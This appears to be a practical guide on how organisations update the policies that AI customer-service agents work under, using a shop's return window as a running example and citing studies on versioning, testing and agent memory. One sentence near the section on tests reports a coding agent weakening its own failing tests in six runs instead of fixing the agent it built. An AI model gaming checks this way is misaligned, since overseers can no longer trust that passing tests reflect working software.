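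The model was small and is now old, and some of its errors came from extracting text from the official gazette's two-column PDFs. These extraction errors particularly affected the Income Tax Act, where only 30% of single amendments were exact. Newer models with clean text would probably do much better. The test also left out five gazette issues with retroactive amendments, because the daily copies of the law used as the answer key did not show backdated changes.

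## What to do when the policy a model works under changes

A shop writes its own return policy and can publish every version in full, whereas a legislature may leave others to assemble the current text of its statutes. The shop still has to find each place where its agent gets the rule, decide when the new version takes effect and how to handle returns already under way, and test the agent before customers use it.

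### Where the rule is stored

Different people usually maintain the places where a rule can be stored:

| Place | Who can change it | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, or whoever trained the shop's own version | The model may know the old window from public web pages |
| Prompt | The team that runs the agent | Worked examples that still count 30 days |
| Document store | The staff responsible for the policy | Old copies under other file names |
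| Program code | Programmers | Reminder emails and ready-made replies |

Agents built by AI systems often contain extra copies of a rule. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build customer-service agents from a company's records. Of the agents built with OpenAI's Codex and its strongest model, 73% contained ready-made replies, and 33% worked from a shortened rewrite of the policy. Replacing the original policy document would not update the replies or the rewrite. One person at the shop should therefore be responsible for making the change in all four places.

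### When the new rule starts

If the team replaces the prompt on 10 February, when the shop announces the 14-day window, the agent will start refusing valid returns. If the team waits until 5 March, the agent will promise 30 days to people who bought a kettle on 2 March. A prompt that gives both windows and their dates avoids both problems, and the team can install it any day before 1 March.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes different approval procedures for loosening and tightening the limits on agents. A change that lets agents do more, such as a higher payment ceiling, needs two signatures in advance. A change that lets them do less takes effect at once, because a refusal creates no new security risk. This protects the organisation better than it protects customers. A shorter return window, for example, reduces what the agent may grant, so it would take effect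 at once and deny February's customers refunds the shop owes them.

If a change turns out to be a mistake, under the same proposal the organisation would publish the old wording as a new version rather than reactivate the old entry, which could also restore permissions it has since withdrawn.

### An identity check that outlived its policy

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a failure at a US consumer-credit business that used agents to verify the identity of new applicants. The compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra check. An automated feed delivered the new document, but because a reviewer had not yet approved it, the agents kept retrieving the old version and demanding the extra check. Neither the agents nor routine monitoring detected the problem, which an internal audit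 later found.

Guda and colleagues present this as a real event in a system they deployed. They don't name the institution, its audit records are confidential, and they don't report how many applicants the failure affected or how long it lasted. Their account is also inconsistent. In one passage they blame the wait for human approval, but in another they describe the approval step as the remedy that followed the failure.

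The agent used the latest approved version, as its designers intended. A monitor that checked only for approved versions would have passed every case. To catch this failure, someone has to compare the compliance team's list of changes with the documents the agent can retrieve.

It is also debatable whether the old policy had ended. The compliance team considered its update final, but the system was set up to require approval before a change took effect. An organisation should decide in advance whether a rule comes into force when it is updated or when it is approved. Under the two-signature proposal, dropping an identity check would count as loosening a limit, so the wait for approval would be deliberate.

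Guda and colleagues recommend that the dates set by the compliance team take priority over the date of approval. If a new version has arrived but nobody has approved it, the system should send the affected cases to a person. This is sensible if approval takes hours, but if it takes weeks, the reviewers may get more cases than they can handle, since about one case in five already went to a person.

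Their procedure for finding the current policy takes the highest-numbered approved version that is valid today. Using today's date is probably right for checks on new applicants, but it would be wrong for the shop. On 12 March, the procedure would find the 14-day rule for a kettle bought in February. The shop should search by date of purchase instead.

### What regulators ask for

The regulatory guidance that Guda and colleagues cite is mostly about supervision and records. In April 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models but excluded generative AI and AI agents from it. The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, treats agents as a separate category. It lists limits on agents' behaviour for firms to consider and holds firms responsible for decisions that AI influences.

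The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. From 2 December 2027, those duties will apply to systems that assess creditworthiness. None of the provisions that Guda and colleagues describe sets a deadline for updating an agent with a revised policy.

Organisations have a reason to record which version of a policy an agent applied. US lenders, for example, must give accurate reasons when they turn someone down, which is difficult if nobody knows which policy the agent used. The system Guda and colleagues describe stored each case number with the policy document's identifier, a digital fingerprint of the version and the time of retrieval.

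### Cases already open

Makers of business-process software have long had to deal with cases that are open when a procedure changes. Red Hat's *Updating Processes* lists three options: a case can finish under the old procedure, stop and restart under the new one, or move to the new one partway through. Flowable's *Model Migration* recommends leaving cases alone if they finish within about a day and no regulation requires a change, and considering a move if they run for years and regulations may change in the meantime. Flowable explains that to move a case, staff have to match each step of the old procedure to a step of the new one.

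These options concern the procedure, which can change separately from the rule that governs a case. Suppose the shop introduces a new return form on 1 March, along with the 14-day return window. A customer who bought a kettle in February can use the new form and still has 30 days to return it. If the shop's software applies "version 2" of both the form and the window to her case, it will wrongly shorten her window to 14 days.

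Some conversations can also be open when the policy changes. If the agent has already told a customer "30 days", that answer stays in the conversation after the shop replaces the prompt. Models follow new information less readily after they have given an answer, so it is safer to start a new conversation with the new prompt. The shop should also search any notes the agent keeps about customers, since a note like "has 30 days to return items" may be wrong for the customer's next purchase.

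### Choosing how to deliver the change

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full new text in the prompt | The model processes the text with every request | The text leaves out the old rule or its dates |
| Short note naming what it replaces | A few minutes of writing | The model combines the note and the old text incorrectly |
| Document store filtered by date | Someone has to maintain every version and its dates | The filter uses the wrong date, or a version is missing |
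| Retraining | New examples, training and a full retest | The old rule persists, or unrelated answers change |
| Fixed check in program code | A programmer has to update each rule | The agent supplies the wrong date or ignores the result |

For a policy of a few pages, the best default is to include the full text in every prompt. If the policy is 5,000 tokens long and a shop handles 20,000 requests each month, the model processes an extra 100 million tokens in that time, though this costs less if the operator can reuse the processed text.

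A note is useful for an urgent change if it names the section it replaces and the purchases it affects. But the shop should soon merge it into a new full text of the policy, because notes accumulate, and a model that has to apply four of them to one document is more likely to make a mistake.

A store of rules filtered by date makes sense when the rules are too long for the prompt or change often, as in tax law. It worked very well on questions that stated the relevant date, but in real cases somebody has to identify that date. Retraining should be the last choice for a rule that may change again, because agents trained on one policy have had trouble following amendments, and edits to a model's weights can affect its answers to related questions.

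Thresholds and deadlines belong in program code wherever possible. The agent passes the purchase date to a function, which calculates the deadline by adding 30 days if the date is before 1 March and 14 days otherwise. Programmers can test this function without a language model. The agent should quote the date the function returns, because it could otherwise tell the customer "30 days" even when the function has calculated the deadline correctly. Code is less suitable for conditions that require judgement, such as whether a kettle looks unused.

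Code can also enforce the order of steps. In an experiment from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a company's policy required the agent to offer a customer a free extension after an outage, then a 50% service credit if the customer declined. The agents retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials, but the system recorded the required credit in only 54. The software didn't enforce this order, so the result depended on whether the model followed the policy.

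### An acceptance test

Before the new policy goes live, the shop should test the whole agent, including its search system and code. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) recommends separating what must stay the same from what the organisation has deliberately changed. The shop should therefore ask the agent about the new return window, rules that did not change, and purchases that the old window still covers.

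Asking the agent for the last possible day of return is better than asking a question with only two possible answers. If the agent accepts the March kettle on day 20, it may have applied the old rule or miscounted the days. For a kettle bought on 10 March, the last day is 24 March under the new rule and 9 April under the old one. An answer of 23 March matches neither, so it is probably a counting mistake.

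Suppose the shop asks 200 questions in each of three groups and gets these results:

| Group | Correct | Matched the wrong version | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from 1 March | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Purchases before 1 March | 186 | 8 | 6 |
| Unchanged rules | 188 | – | 12 |

The agent answered 87% of all the questions correctly, but its stale error rate for purchases from 1 March was 20% (40 out of 200). With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 26%. Other errors were about equally rare in all three groups, so the agent can handle questions of this kind. The shop should therefore look for what is causing the old answer.

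After a correction, the shop should run all three groups again. If errors from using the old window fall from 40 to zero but wrong answers about earlier purchases rise from 8 to 60, the agent is now applying the new window to those earlier purchases too. Results on the unchanged rules will show whether the correction damaged anything else, if the shop also tested those rules before making it.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The same rule applies here. If the true stale error rate is p, the chance of seeing no stale answers in 300 independent trials is

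(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent that gives the old window to about 1% of customers would still pass the test 5% of the time. An agent that passes could therefore give the old window to 50 of the next 5,000 customers who ask. To lower this limit from about 1% to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 trials without a stale answer.

The trials also have to be independent and use questions like those customers ask. Asking 30 questions ten times each does not amount to 300 independent trials, because the agent may answer a question the same way every time. The test should also include purchases made just before and just after midnight on 1 March.

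Checking only the top search result can be misleading. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) compared two ways of managing an agent's memory that returned the same top result for every test question. When the results had no dates, the agent's accuracy still differed between the two methods by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 with another. The lower-ranked results evidently mattered, so the shop should also check those for old versions and judge the agent by its final answers.

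An agent that edits the policy should not be able to edit the test. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, one coding agent weakened its own failing tests in six runs instead of correcting the customer-service agent.

### Agents that revise their own record of the policy

Some researchers have agents keep a record of the policy and update it from feedback. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) stores a separate entry for each kind of action, such as cancelling an insured flight. The entry lists when the rule applies, what the agent must check and who is eligible. After each task, a second model reviews the conversation and a developer's comments, then adds an entry, revises one or makes no change.

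They tested this on cases where the written policy differed from what the company wanted. For example, an airline's policy allowed refunds on insured tickets for "health or weather reasons", but the intended rule covered other unforeseen reasons too. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks:

| What the agent had | Completed a task in one attempt | Completed it in all four attempts |
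|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, told only whether it passed or failed | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, with explanations of the expected action | 74% | 48% |
| Clarifications written by people | 90% | 87% |

The first row is low partly because these tasks are based on ones that leading models consistently failed. PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap to the human clarifications on single attempts, but the agent was much less consistent. One revision made the refund rule too broad, and the agent allowed a cancellation it should have refused. A later task exposed the mistake and led to another revision.

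A shop that knows what has changed should write the new rule itself. PolicyBank is more useful for finding places where the wording doesn't match what the shop intended. Choi and colleagues did not test dated revisions, and the entries they describe have no field for the period in which a rule applies, so changing "30 days" to "14 days" could erase the rule for February purchases.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that marking a rule as superseded requires a store that holds both the current and the earlier version, each with its date and authority. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, built a system that keeps both. Called ARIA, it compares customers of TikTok Pay with names on watchlists and asks human experts when it is unsure. Each rule in its store is marked as valid, potentially outdated or superseded,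 and a superseded rule has a link to its successor. ARIA ranks the rules by

score = status weight × e^(−λt) × relevance

where t is the time since an expert last confirmed the rule or its status changed, and λ sets how quickly the score falls with time. A valid rule has a status weight of 1 and a superseded rule has a weight of 0.

Giving old rules a weight of 0 keeps them out of new cases, but it would also hide the 30-day window from an agent handling a February purchase. The time term lowers the ranking of a rule that has been correct for years until somebody confirms it again. Weighting rules by when they were in force would suit the shop better, with a weight of 1 for the version that applied on the purchase date.

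Detecting conflicts between rules helped ARIA find slightly more true matches, 130 of 156 compared with 125 without it. Removing the time-based ranking didn't change the matches found but slightly increased false alarms. These results cover all cases in the stream, so they don't show how well ARIA handled the ones that a rule change affected.

The way a customer phrases a question can also bring back an old record. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin asked about neighbourhoods in Seattle. The memory system ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth. A customer who asks "How do I use my 30-day return?" could likewise bring back the shop's old return policy.

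### When company records contradict each other

Some organisations have no single policy text to revise. Shi and colleagues recreated this situation for a coding agent, using handbooks, emails, chat messages, screenshots and recordings. In some email threads, a later decision replaced an earlier one without mentioning it, so the agent had to use dates and content to work out which rule was current. The agent could also question a simulated client.

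Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, built agents that passed 23.9% of the evaluation conversations. Agents built by an expert who knew the correct policy passed 82.2%. In the largest set of records, each coding agent opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches. A search for "return window" can easily miss an email that reads "from March we only do two weeks".

In tasks where only the client knew some of the requirements, coding agents that asked no questions averaged 0.16 out of 1, and those that asked at least four averaged 0.50. The agents that asked more may also have been better in other ways. Still, asking took little effort, with questions to the client making up only 0.3% of all the agents' steps. The test ended when the agent delivered its product, so it did not measure how well these agents keep a policy up to date afterwards. An organisation can help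 by stating in every announcement which rule it replaces and from what date.

### Whether better models with search make this unnecessary

Models that search well may already be able to find the current version of a public rule in many cases, if it has a clear, dated web page. But an agent has to decide to search, and it may not do so when the information it already has seems settled.

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short notes from earlier work and let them check the sources of two. One note warned against a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The main test used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They checked the warning's source about one time in five and followed the withdrawn warning in about three quarters of cases. When the experiment used one of the two checks to show them the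 current record, they followed it in 145 of 150 decisions.

The limit of two checks mattered, since models allowed four checked the warning's source 89% of the time. In a related test, a sentence telling the models to prefer notes that state a limit also solved most of the problem, but showing the date of the latest record did not clearly change which sources they checked. For a return policy, the operator can avoid the problem by having software fetch the right version before every answer.

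Stronger models also don't fully make up for a poor record. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested models on 78 questions about facts that had changed during a user's conversations. GPT-5.4 got 92% right with the full conversations and 77% with only its own notes. For the older GPT-4.1, the figures were 91% and 64%, so the newer model narrowed the gap from 27 points to 15. The notes were limited to 300 characters, a much stricter limit than most operators would need. But giving a smaller model 24 times as much space for notes did not improve its accuracy on much longer conversations.

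A model also can't find some of the information it needs on the web, such as whether a compliance team regards an unapproved document as binding, or whether a shop wants its new return window to depend on the date of purchase or the date of the return. Someone in the organisation has to decide these things and write them down where the model will receive them.
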